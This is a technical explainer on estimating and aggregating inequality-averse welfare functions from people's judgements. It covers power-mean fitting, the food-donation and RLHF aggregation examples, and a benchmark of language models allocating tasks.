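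In the pairwise version, the judge only chooses between two distributions, so each answer is less informative. With two equally weighted people, the better option can change at most once as γ rises. For (16, 1) and (5, 5), it changes at a γ of about 0.76. With three people, it can change back. For example, (2, 2, 20) beats (1.9, 8, 8) when γ is below about 0.66, because its total is higher, and above about 14.5, because its minimum is higher, but it loses in between.

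Pardeshi and colleagues show that with d people and known weights, the better option in a comparison can change at most 2d − 1 times as p varies. For m comparisons, these changes divide the possible values of p into at most (2d − 1)m + 1 intervals, and every p within an interval gives the same answers. A judge could answer m comparisons in 2^m ways. With 18 people and nine comparisons, there are 512 possible sets of answers, and power means can produce at most 316 of them. Learning from examples is possible because the family cannot fit every set of answers. The largest number of comparisons for which it can produce every set of answers grows with log d, and so does the number of examples the software needs for a given accuracy.

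If the weights are unknown, the software must also estimate d − 1 of them. For a fixed p, each comparison divides the possible weights along a flat boundary, as in linear classification, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d. Letting p vary multiplies this number by at most log d, so it grows no faster than d log d.

These results describe how the required number of comparisons grows, and that number can be large. With 18 people and known weights, the paper's formula gives no useful guarantee for 10,000 comparisons. For a million, it guarantees with 95% probability that the fitted rule's error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best power mean's. The formula covers the worst case, and the software does much better in simulations.

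### Judges who make mistakes

Judges sometimes give answers that don't reflect their own rule. If each answer has the same probability ρ of being wrong, the number of examples needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 2.8 when one answer in five is wrong. But people are more likely to slip when two options are nearly equal. Pardeshi and colleagues therefore also use a logistic noise model, in which the probability that the judge prefers u to v is

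1 / (1 + e^(−τ(log M(u) − log M(v)))),

where M is the power mean under the judge's true rule. At τ = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and a higher τ means more reliable answers. The software estimates τ along with p and the weights.

Under this model, small-stakes questions are an inefficient way to estimate a judge's γ. Suppose one hypothetical judge has γ = 2 and another has γ = 10, with τ set to 10, a value that Pardeshi and colleagues use in one of their simulations. When offered (49.1, 51) instead of (50, 50), the first judge accepts 50.2% of the time and the second 49.8%, so it would take roughly 200,000 answers to tell them apart with 95% confidence. When offered (30, 300) instead of (50, 50), the first accepts about 70% of the time and the second about 1%, so a handful of answers is enough.

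### The food-donation simulations

The fitting software tries 71 values of p, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1. For each value, it adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to reduce the error. It starts from several different points because the search can stop at weights that aren't the best. It then keeps the p with the lowest error. This range of p corresponds to γ from −2.5 to 4.5, so the software could not return the 5.55 that fits the judgement about Ann and Bob at a level of 50. Of the 71 values, 25 favour the better off.

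Pardeshi and colleagues tested the software on 18 of the models that Lee and colleagues had fitted to the choices of stakeholders in the organisation 412 Food Rescue. Each model predicts how much its stakeholder would favour sending a donation to a given recipient organisation, based on features such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Pardeshi and colleagues treated these predictions as the welfare levels of 18 people.

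The judge, however, was simulated. The researchers chose a p and a random set of weights, calculated the resulting judgements, added noise and checked whether the software could recover p and the weights. They set p to 2.72 in the cardinal test and to −1.62 and 1.62 in the pairwise tests. With more data and less noise, the estimated weights approached the true ones, and the fitted rules predicted new judgements about as well as the true rules did. This shows that the method works when the judge uses a power mean, but not which rule anyone at 412 Food Rescue uses.

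This setup would not measure priority to the hungry, even with a human judge. The 18 "people" are staff, volunteers, donors and representatives of recipient organisations. Lee and colleagues left out the organisations' clients, partly because clients generally knew little about how food rescue worked. A high γ would give priority to the stakeholder who liked a decision least, and that could be a volunteer who dislikes long drives.

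The estimates of p were more variable for p = −1.62 than for p = 1.62. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest this is because changing a negative p affects the fit less. In the (16, 1) example, the power mean falls from 8.5 to 4 as p goes from 1 to 0, but only from 1.41 to 1.26 as p goes from −2 to −3, since it is already close to the minimum. The method is therefore least precise for strongly prioritarian judges, although the difference between a γ of 3 and a γ of 4 can matter a lot when large losses are at stake.

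A designer who wants a prioritarian rule also has to exclude values of p above 1. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) allow only p of 1 or less in a system that helps health programmes allocate resources, and they let the user select the rule instead of inferring it. *Optimal Voting* (2026) includes the extreme case above 1, which scores an outcome by its best-off person, but describes it as largely representing unfairness. If the judge's answers fit a p of 1.6 best, a search capped at 1 will hide this and classify the judge as a utilitarian. The designer should therefore run the unrestricted search too and, if the best fit is above 1, find out why the answers favour the better off.

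### Accurate on small stakes, wrong on large ones

All these guarantees assume that future comparisons come from the same source as the training comparisons. A rule that predicts 99% of a dispatcher's choices about bread may mispredict most choices where much more is at stake.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two people each have a welfare of 50. A program could leave them there, or let one lose some welfare so that the other gains more than the first loses. Every training question uses the same gain and a random loss between zero and that gain. The table compares the answers of Atkinson rules with γ = 1 and γ = 5.

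| Gain in the training questions | Share of questions on which the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 34% |

Suppose the judge's γ is 5 but the software estimates it as 1. If the questions involve gains of 0.1, the software will still correctly predict more than 99% of the judge's answers to new questions of the same kind. But suppose two people are both at 50, and a program has to decide whether to lower one to 40 so that the other can gain. With γ = 1, any gain above 12.5 justifies the loss, whereas with γ = 5 no gain is large enough.

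With enough error-free answers, the software could eventually tell these two rules apart, because it would find the few questions on which they differ. More data can't help if two rules agree on every question asked. Suppose one rule adds up log w for each person, and another adds up a function that equals log w up to 60 and then rises in a straight line at a tenth of the slope log w has at 60. The two rules give identical answers whenever nobody is above 60, but the first ranks (40, 70) above (50, 50) and the second ranks it below.

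Fitting only power means excludes the second rule without showing that the judge rejects it. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that imitating a policymaker in other domains could raise ethical problems if the model is wrong. They think the axioms behind power means reduce this risk, but this is true only if the judge accepts ratio-scale invariance.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) assume only that people prefer more of each objective to less. They prove that the information needed to find the best outcome for just two people then grows exponentially with the number of objectives in the worst case. A designer therefore has to assume some formula, and should choose questions whose answers could show it to be wrong.

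### Choosing the questions

The first step is to ask people for judgements at several levels of overall welfare and with several sizes of gain and loss, including the largest the system will face. Questions at a single level can't detect inequality aversion that changes with overall welfare, as it does in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*.

Zilberstein and colleagues also separate their questions from current practice. They ask people to compare system-wide outcomes, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplants, whereas earlier studies of organ allocation often asked which of two patients should come first. The outcomes need not be achievable today, so the fitted preferences can still apply when the supply of donors or the available policies change. But they assume that value is a weighted sum of the objectives, one of which is equity. The fitted weights therefore show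 how much people care about the chosen measure of equity, not how a benefit's importance falls as its recipient becomes better off.

The questions should also depend on earlier answers, because most randomly chosen questions are ones whose answers the software could already guess. With a single unknown, γ, the simplest method is to halve the range each time. Suppose we start with a range from 0 to 8 and two people at 50:

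1. The judge prefers (40, 139) to (50, 50), so γ is below about 4.
2. The judge prefers (50, 50) to (40, 67), so γ is above about 2.
3. The judge prefers (50, 50) to (40, 76), so γ is above about 3.

Three answers have narrowed the range from 8 to 1, if the judge made no mistakes and uses an Atkinson rule. Existing estimates can help choose the initial range. For life satisfaction, the median γ was 0.48 in a British survey by Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*

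Machine-learning researchers have used this approach for metric elicitation, the related problem of finding out how much someone minds different kinds of error. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) showed how to do this with few questions by asking people which of two classifiers they prefer. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, added considerations such as money and delay, but tested the method only on synthetic data. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) combines adaptive questions with the Bradley-Terry model, the type of noise model that inspired the logistic one above. Zilberstein and colleagues needed about 40 questions per participant on average.

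Human tests of these methods are still small. In *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020), ten people answered a series of adaptive questions and then fifteen more to check the result. For nine of the ten, the fitted metric matched over 85% of the check answers. In a test of the same design, described in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), the software drew all the check questions from within 0.1 of one central point. Such a test can show that a metric predicts choices near that point, but not whether it predicts choices further away. For a welfare function, the designer should reserve some questions with much higher stakes for the final check.

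A system also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. *RIGA* (2023) uses a standard called minimax regret. For each option, the software calculates the largest possible shortfall from the best option, under any parameters that still fit the answers. It picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall, and keeps asking questions until that shortfall is tolerable. For example, if the judge's γ is between 3 and 4, every possible value favours sending the food van to the poorer neighbourhood, which gives (5, 5) instead of (16, 1), so that decision needs no more questions. A program that will make thousands of decisions has to run this check on the most consequential ones too.

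*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) tested a method of this kind with online workers. The workers compared policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients, based on real British data. The study compared questions chosen to guard against the worst case with questions chosen at random.

### Letting people see and revise their rule

People may not have a settled rule before anyone asks them for one. Lee and colleagues allowed for this in the WeBuildAI project, in which they worked with stakeholders of 412 Food Rescue for a year. Participants first answered 40 to 50 randomly generated questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, and software fitted a model to each person's answers. In a second session, they wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each feature. Thirteen participants then chose to answer another 50 to 100 questions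 to retrain their models.

Writing a rule made some participants notice their own inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones, and decided while writing her rule that size shouldn't matter. In a third session, a researcher showed participants graphs of two models, one fitted to their answers and one they had written, and every test case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's choice. Of the 15 people who completed this stage, ten chose the fitted model and five chose the one they had written.

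Participants did not always choose the model that best predicted their answers. One man's fitted model predicted 90% of his answers to 50 new questions, while his written rule predicted 76%. He still chose the written rule because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. The format also changed what people cared about. One employee emphasised poverty and income in her written rule, but when comparing pairs of organisations, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model fitted to her answers because she considered it more practical, though her written rule still appealed to her as an ideal.

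*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that some of the food-donation models, built from as many as 100 answers each, predicted comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. The employee's experience shows that such accuracy isn't enough, because both of her models described something she believed. More answers in one format would only have given a more precise estimate of one of them.

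For a welfare function, the equivalent of the third session is to show the judge some consequences of their γ. The judge's γ, which is between 3 and 4, implies that if one of two equally well-off people lost 30% of their welfare, no gain to the other could make up for it. At γ = 4, the same is true of a 21% loss. The judge might accept this, or might want to reconsider preferring (50, 50) to (40, 76). Whoever chooses which consequences to show can steer the judge's revisions, so a fair set would include some cases that make a high γ look bad and some that make a low γ look bad.

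*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for sharing out public budgets, also takes this participatory approach. Before the algorithm runs, a citizens' committee sets some of its parameters. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their part of a virtual budget. The receipts come too late to change the decision, but they could help people choose different parameters next time.

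### Comparing formulas and keeping a range

The answers of the judge with a γ between 3 and 4 also fit a Kolm-Pollak rule with α between about 0.057 and 0.069, and a two-person Gini rule that gives the worse-off person between 2.6 and 8.9 times as much weight as the better-off person. If the judge uses one of these three rules, two more questions are enough to tell which.

| Question | Atkinson | Kolm-Pollak | Two-person Gini |
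|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) or (80, 300)? | (80, 300) | (100, 100) | (80, 300) |
| (50, 50) or (49.1, 51)? | (49.1, 51) | (49.1, 51) | (50, 50) |

The first question doubles the starting level and the loss, which changes the answer under Kolm-Pollak but not under Atkinson. The second is the judgement about Ann and Bob, which detects the Gini rule's kink at equality. Small-stakes questions are therefore still useful, as long as they aren't the only basis for setting γ. For larger groups, the designer could estimate rank weights separately, with methods like the one in *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022).

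A more flexible formula doesn't always predict people's judgements better. Lee and colleagues tried neural networks and decision trees on their participants' answers, but a linear model was the most accurate. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models their participants' answers and written explanations, but none predicted choices better than the weighted sum. Both studies tested the models on the kinds of question participants had already answered, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would predict judgements about much larger tradeoffs.

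Sometimes no formula fits all of a judge's answers. The small-stakes answers may imply a γ of 1 and the large-stakes ones a γ of 4, and the judge may stand by both after seeing the conflict. Averaging them to 2.5 would give a rule that matches neither set of answers, so it is more honest to keep the whole range. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) did something similar. It measured each participant's priorities in four ways, including direct weights and comparisons of routes, and stored an interval instead of a single set of weights.

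A program with a range of γ from 1 to 4 can act on its own when every value in the range ranks the options the same way. For example, it would choose (5, 5) over (16, 1). But (40, 70) is better than (50, 50) at γ = 1 and worse at γ = 4, so the program should pass that decision to a person. If it passes on too many decisions, the judgements don't yet support automation.

### When judges disagree

Different judges may have different rules even if each is consistent. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) asked online participants which measures of performance and fairness mattered most in a job-matching system, and sorted their answers into five clusters. People in two clusters had no particular preference for any fairness measure, and the other three clusters differed in which ones they preferred, so an average of all these views may not match anyone's.

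Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, distinguish three ways to combine people's judgements. A designer can fit one model to everyone's pooled answers, or fit a model for each person and then either have the models vote on every decision or average their parameters. With welfare functions, the designer can also average the scores that the judges' rules give. These methods can all lead to different decisions.

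Suppose two judges are utilitarians and the third has a γ of 3. They must choose between (14, 1), (12, 2) and (5, 5). The table gives the power mean of each distribution under each judge's rule, the average of the three judges' scores, and the power mean at the judges' average γ, which is 1.

| Distribution | Each utilitarian's score | Third judge's score | Average of the three scores | Score at average γ |
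|---|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 1) | 7.5 | 1.41 | 5.47 | 3.74 |
| (12, 2) | 7 | 2.79 | 5.60 | 4.90 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A vote chooses (14, 1), averaging the scores chooses (12, 2), and averaging γ chooses (5, 5). None of the three methods is obviously neutral. Averaging γ lets a single extreme judge decide almost everything, and one supporter of leximin makes the average infinite. The median γ avoids that, but here it lets the two utilitarians fully determine the result. The result of averaging scores depends on their scale. Power means are at least all in units of welfare, whereas raw Atkinson scores for different values of γ are not comparable.

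Voting case by case also means that the third judge always loses, because the two utilitarians always agree. Baharav and colleagues study this problem for rules that score options by weighting their features. Suppose 60% of people want one set of weights and 40% want almost exactly the opposite. The ordinary average favors the majority, so the minority disagrees with nearly every ranking. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each set of weights as a direction and average the angles. The resulting rule here agrees with the majority on about 60% of pairs and with the minority on about 40%. They prove that everyone gets at least their proportional share of agreement in the long run, provided the options are spread evenly in every direction. The theorem applies to weights on features, not to exponents such as γ.

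They also tested five methods on three sets of real preferences, including the food-donation data. People's weights in the original data were similar enough that every method treated them proportionally. The methods differed only after the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more. A designer could therefore first measure how much the judges disagree, since the choice of method may hardly matter if they mostly agree.

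WeBuildAI used a vote in which each participant's model ranked all the eligible organisations for each donation. An organisation got more points the higher it ranked, a method known as the Borda rule. Almost all participants thought that some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The three employees who took part therefore had about 15 votes each out of 100. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI systems assembled from many contributors' models could use the same kind of vote, but does not implement one.

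Lee and colleagues ran the resulting algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. Inequality between organisations fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm, on an index where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all. Random allocation would have scored 32. The algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas, and its median trip was slightly shorter (5.5 miles instead of 6.15).

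The vote achieved this without anyone choosing a γ, so there is no γ to inspect. To learn what such a system would do when much more is at stake, a designer has to run it on invented cases with large stakes and show the results to the people whose models were used in the vote. In 412 Food Rescue's version, a dispatcher makes the final decision after seeing the twelve highest-scoring organisations and how each stakeholder group ranked them.

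## AI systems that aggregate welfare: built-in rules and observed behaviour

The designers of some AI systems, unlike the builders of 412 Food Rescue's vote, have written a value of γ into the code. Many more have trained systems on the judgements of thousands of people without specifying how to weigh disagreements. Other researchers have begun asking language models to distribute things among people, to see which rule the models' choices fit.

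### Choosing a statement for a group

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system with an adjustable γ. The researchers put British participants into groups of four or five and asked everyone to write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate consensus statements. A reward model then predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each statement, based on that participant's written opinion. The program combined each statement's predictions using a power mean and picked the statement with the highest score. By changing γ, the designers could switch from maximising average predicted agreement to maximising the lowest predicted agreement in the group, without retraining.

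Participants preferred the utilitarian setting's statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time. On questions that had divided a group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with one of the setting's statements in 41% of rounds, compared with 32% when the program skipped the selection step.

Bakker and colleagues then compared three settings with human raters: utilitarian, γ = 1 and egalitarian. None of the settings scored best on the measure of welfare it was meant to maximise. The only clear difference was that statements chosen for their average agreement had higher minimum agreement than statements chosen for their minimum agreement, the opposite of what was expected.

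One likely reason is that everyone in a group often rates a good statement higher. When one group discussed banning smoking in the home, its four members rated the utilitarian setting's statement 5, 7, 3 and 7 out of 7. They rated a statement written without the selection step 4, 6, 2 and 4. All four rated the first statement higher, so every value of γ ranks it higher too. Prediction errors may also have hurt the egalitarian setting, because it relies on the prediction for a single person, whereas the utilitarian setting uses an average, in which errors partly cancel. The result therefore doesn't show that γ is unimportant. γ would matter more if a statement could please some members a great deal only by displeasing others.

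### From welfare scores to votes

The best-known successor is the Habermas Machine, which DeepMind researchers introduced in October 2024. Unlike the earlier approach, it does not use a welfare function. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) says the earlier approach relied on the questionable assumption that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed against another's. The Habermas Machine predicts how each person would rank the statements and combines the rankings in a vote. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), it uses the Schulze method, a voting rule based on majorities in head-to-head comparisons. Participants then rank the top four statements themselves. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements.

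A vote avoids comparing strengths of preference, but it can choose an option that no sum or concave rule would choose. Suppose five people rate statement A at 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1, and all rate statement B at 5. A wins the vote by three to two. B is better at every γ from zero upwards, because its total is higher, 25 to 20, and its ratings are equal.

A designer who has only rankings can still give some priority to the worse off by guessing the welfare behind them. *Optimal Voting* shows how to convert a given power mean into points for each place in a ranking. Each place earns the average value of f for an option that people rank there. Suppose there are three statements, and each person's welfare from each one is a random number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, moving up from last place to second is worth as much as moving from second to first. At γ = 1, it is worth twice as much. If the rule is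 the minimum, the designer should choose the statement that the fewest people rank last. These rules are the best on average when there are many voters, but they depend on the assumed range of welfare. If welfare ran from 10 to 11 instead, the two moves would be worth almost the same even at γ = 1.

Other successors have kept an explicit welfare rule. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) searches for a statement while writing it, a few words at a time. It scores the statement for each person by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and judges it by the worst score. This applies the minimum rule to a new proxy for welfare, but a statement that sounds like something a person might write may not serve that person well.

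The number of candidates limits all these systems. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines whether 16 sampled statements can represent the practically infinite number a group might consider. If all 16 ignore a minority's main concern, no voting rule or value of γ can select a statement that addresses it.

### What a pooled reward model adds up

Most language models learn from people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers usually pool the comparisons to train one reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the resulting system optimises an implicit aggregation rule, whether or not anyone meant to choose one.

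Pooling users' comparisons generally does not produce a utilitarian rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that the standard method favours the Borda winner, the response with the highest average share of wins against the others. With two responses, this is the one that gets more votes. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that a reward model should instead add up users' utilities.

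Suppose response B would leave five people at a welfare of 10 each, while response A would raise three of them to 12 and lower the other two to 2. In the Bradley-Terry model, people make fewer mistakes when the difference between two options is larger. If one unit of welfare counts as one unit in that model, each of the three picks A 88% of the time, and the other two almost always pick B. About 53% of the pooled comparisons then favour A, so the reward model scores A higher. Yet A lowers total welfare from 50 to 40 and makes it less equal, so both utilitarians and prioritarians would choose B. The reward model favours A because the two people who would lose 8 units each can do no more than pick B every time.

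*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) also describes a trained model that keeps some randomness instead of always giving the highest-scoring response. If the questions people ask the model resemble those in training, pooled RLHF has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. In the example, the model would give response A 53% of the time.

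*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single model is the one with the highest average reward across types of user. It adds that to find this model, developers may need to know the identity or type of the annotator who made each comparison, which the data often omit.

### Putting a welfare rule into training

A designer who has separate data for each group can choose the aggregation rule explicitly. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) trains a model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes how Zhong and colleagues, also in 2024, learned a separate reward for each party and then optimised one model for the sum, product or minimum of those rewards. The 2026 paper applies a welfare function earlier, when deciding whose feedback to collect next.

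Maximin across groups, unlike maximin across people, can overlook the worst-off people. If everyone in one group is at 6, and half of another group is at 2 and half at 12, the second group has the higher average, so the rule gives priority to the first. The people at 2 get no priority unless the designer makes them a separate group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives guarantees for many overlapping groups at once, which makes the choice of groups somewhat less critical, but someone still has to specify the groups in advance.

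Some methods resemble a concave rule but work differently. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates how hard each stakeholder will be to satisfy and gives more weight to the hardest. Unlike a concave rule, it sets the weights before it scores any response, so they stay the same however badly a response treats someone. *GTAlign* (2025) uses the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the language model's welfare, which is the power mean at γ = 1. Because it combines the welfare of one user and a model, the formula doesn't specify how to treat two users who want different things.

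*When to Ask a Question* (2026) applies γ across users. It studies when a generative AI tool should ask users what they want before producing something. In an invented case, 90% of users want the tool's default output and the other 10% want something unusual. Without a question, the majority get a welfare of 10 and the minority get 2. Asking takes everyone a little time and leaves them all at 9. The average without the question is 9.2, so a utilitarian tool doesn't ask. Under an Atkinson rule, the tool should ask if γ is above about 0.38. A designer who decides how often the tool asks questions is therefore making a trade-off between the two groups, even if they have never thought about distributive justice.

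### A floor under each person's welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a method that tracks how a model affects each individual. It has four steps:

1. Describe every option by a list of features, and use each person's own comparisons to estimate how much they care about each feature.
2. For each question the system will face, calculate how much each person would gain from one option over the other.
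3. Multiply that gain by the probability that the model picks the option, minus one half, and average the results over all the questions. This is the person's welfare, and a model that tosses a coin gives everybody zero.
4. Find the choices that give the highest total welfare without letting anyone fall below a chosen floor.

Welfare in step 3 is linear in the probabilities, so the last step is a standard optimisation problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single setting of the model's parameters can produce the result exactly or approximate it as closely as the designer likes.

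Here is a small invented case with two equally common questions. In each, the model chooses between X and Y.

| Question | Ann's and Bob's gain from X (each) | Cat's gain from X | Chance of X with the highest total | Chance of X when nobody may fall below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 100% | 25% |

Without a floor, the model always picks X. Ann and Bob each have a welfare of 1.75 and Cat has −1.5, so she would be better off with a coin toss. With a floor of zero, the model usually picks Y on the second question, because helping Cat there reduces Ann and Bob's welfare less than it would on the first. Cat rises to zero, Ann and Bob fall to 0.625 each, and the total drops from 2 to 1.25.

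The result is the same as if the designer had kept a weighted sum and given Cat 1.5 times as much weight as the others. In general, the method gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below the floor, and just enough to bring them up to it. But a strict floor can impose very large total losses on other people. If a thousand people shared Ann's preferences, each of them would still have to fall from 1.75 to 0.625 to protect Cat. No gain to the others could justify pushing her below zero, however large it was or however many people shared it. Steeply curved functions were hard to accept because they had this kind of implication.

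Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer constraint, public spirit, which, unlike a strict floor, allows a limited trade-off between one person's loss and everyone's gain. At its midpoint, it allows a loss to one person if the average gain is at least as large. Always picking X would leave Cat 1.5 worse off. With Ann and Bob, the average gain is only 0.67, so the constraint forbids it. With a thousand people like Ann, the average gain is about 1.75, so the constraint allows it.

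They tried several rules on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. Among the 2,387 annotators in the last dataset, maximising total welfare, pooled RLHF and letting a randomly chosen person decide each harmed some people, meaning it left them worse off than a coin toss would. The floor prevented harm beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, and a tighter floor lowered it more. The loss came from protecting a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below the floor.

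This method protects people from being served badly by the model, which is different from giving priority to the worse off. Someone with a miserable life gets no extra weight if the model serves them slightly better than a coin toss would, while a very well-off person may get a lot if it serves them slightly worse than one.

### The missing zero

A coin toss is a convenient baseline because reward scores, like any scores fitted to pairwise choices, have no natural zero. Comparison data can't show whether every score should be 10 higher. When the software scores responses separately for each person, it can also add a different constant to each person's scores without making its predictions worse.

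Suppose Dee's scores for responses A and B are 7 and 4, and Eli's are 2 and 4. The table shows which response each rule chooses after someone adds constants to the scores. In every row, the model predicts that Dee will pick A 95% of the time and Eli will pick B 88% of the time.

| Added to the scores | A (Dee, Eli) | B (Dee, Eli) | Sum | Atkinson, γ = 1 | Kolm-Pollak, α = 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
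| Nothing | (7, 2) | (4, 4) | A | B | B | B |
| 10 to everyone's | (17, 12) | (14, 14) | A | A | B | B |
| 6 to Eli's only | (7, 8) | (4, 10) | A | A | A | A |

Adding the same constant to everyone's scores can change the choice under the Atkinson rule but not under the other rules in the table. Adding a constant to only one person's scores can change the choice under every rule except the sum, because it changes who appears to be worse off.

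This may be another reason why the egalitarian setting failed in the experiment by Bakker and colleagues. Their reward model learned only which of two statements a given participant preferred, so nothing in its training fixed the overall level of that participant's scores. If it happened to give one participant low scores for every statement, the egalitarian setting would always treat that person as the strongest dissenter, whatever they thought of the statements, while the utilitarian setting would be unaffected.

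The sum also depends on the size of the differences, which is hard to interpret. Someone who picks A 95% of the time gets a difference of about 3, and someone who picks it 73% of the time gets a difference of 1. The first person may care three times as much, or may just read more carefully. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help, because its welfare numbers come from choices between gambles.

Designers can fix the scores in several ways, all of which build in a judgement about welfare:

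- **Subtracting a baseline.** Measuring each person's welfare relative to a coin toss removes the constants. But it makes many scores negative, and the Atkinson formula can't handle those.
- **Standardising.** *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) subtracts the average from each type of reward and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated from a fixed reference set. It does this to combine different qualities of a medical answer. Doing the same to different people's scores would give someone who barely cares about the outcome the same spread as someone whose health depends on it, and would again put many scores below zero.
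- **Setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1.** In the example, this turns A into (1, 0) and B into (0, 1). Every rule that treats people alike is then indifferent, although Dee's original difference was larger than Eli's. Adding a third option that Dee hated would change her scores for A and B.
- **Asking for levels.** Participants in the consensus experiment had rated every statement on a scale with "neutral" in the middle. Bakker and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons for training, which threw that information away. A model that predicted the ratings themselves would at least have a recognisable reference point, though one person's "agree" may mean more than another's.

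The last option seems the most promising for a designer who wants a concave rule, because it involves asking people about the input to f. Even then, a neutral response to a statement doesn't mean that a person's life has zero welfare. The designer should check whether the system's choices stay the same under other plausible zero points before relying on a particular γ.

### Language models as mayors

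Observers can also study how a model divides things without knowing how its developers trained it. In the October 2025 benchmark by Shi and colleagues, a language model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of very different ability. The benchmark consists of 63 simulations of 50 tasks each. A recipient earns a commission for every task it attempts, and if it fails, the mayor can give the task to another recipient.

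Efficiency is return on investment (ROI), the number of successes divided by the recipients' computing costs. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient receives, so it equals 1 when all recipients receive the same number. The overall score is efficiency multiplied by fairness. Shi and colleagues tested 20 models released between March and September 2025, along with simple strategies that use no language model to allocate tasks.

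| Allocator | Fairness | ROI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task to whoever has had the fewest | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Choose among the recipients with the highest ROI so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best of the 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok-4 (16th) | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

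Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models, and the simple fairness strategy beat all 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation and favour productivity even when this leads to severe inequality.

The results don't support that reading. An allocator that aimed only for productivity should have come close to the efficiency strategy's ROI of 122, but the highest ROI of any model was 69. Grok-4 did barely better than random assignment on productivity and much worse on equality. A more ordinary explanation is poor judgement about who is good at the work. At the start, each mayor was given a table of the recipients' scores on general tests. Grok-4's allocations correlated at 0.88 with those scores but only 0.26 with the returns that recipients produced.

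The prompt told every model to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and the simulation reported the current ROI and Gini coefficient after each assignment. The experiment therefore shows how models interpret and carry out a vague instruction, and it can't easily separate that from the values they would apply unprompted.

When Shi and colleagues limited models to a one-sentence explanation of their choices, eight of the nine models allocated tasks less equally, but ROI rose for only five of the nine. The researchers took the rise in inequality as a sign that models become more utilitarian when they think less. However, a less equal allocation is not more utilitarian unless it also produces more output.

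A more basic problem is that the benchmark measures welfare by the number of tasks received. On that measure, total welfare is the number of assignments, and a utilitarian is indifferent about who gets them. Recipients are paid even when they fail, and someone else then gets a turn, so a utilitarian mayor would want more failures. Maximising ROI would make sense for a utilitarian who counted the benefits of the finished work to the rest of the town, but the benchmark doesn't include those other residents.

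Shi and colleagues defend the scoring rule only by saying that it rewards balance, and it also needs a fuller defence. Multiplying fairness by the average number of tasks per recipient would have produced the standard Gini rule (weights 1, 3, 5, …). Multiplying by ROI instead combines inequality in tasks per recipient with efficiency in a different quantity. It also assumes that a 1% rise in ROI makes up for roughly a 1% fall in fairness.

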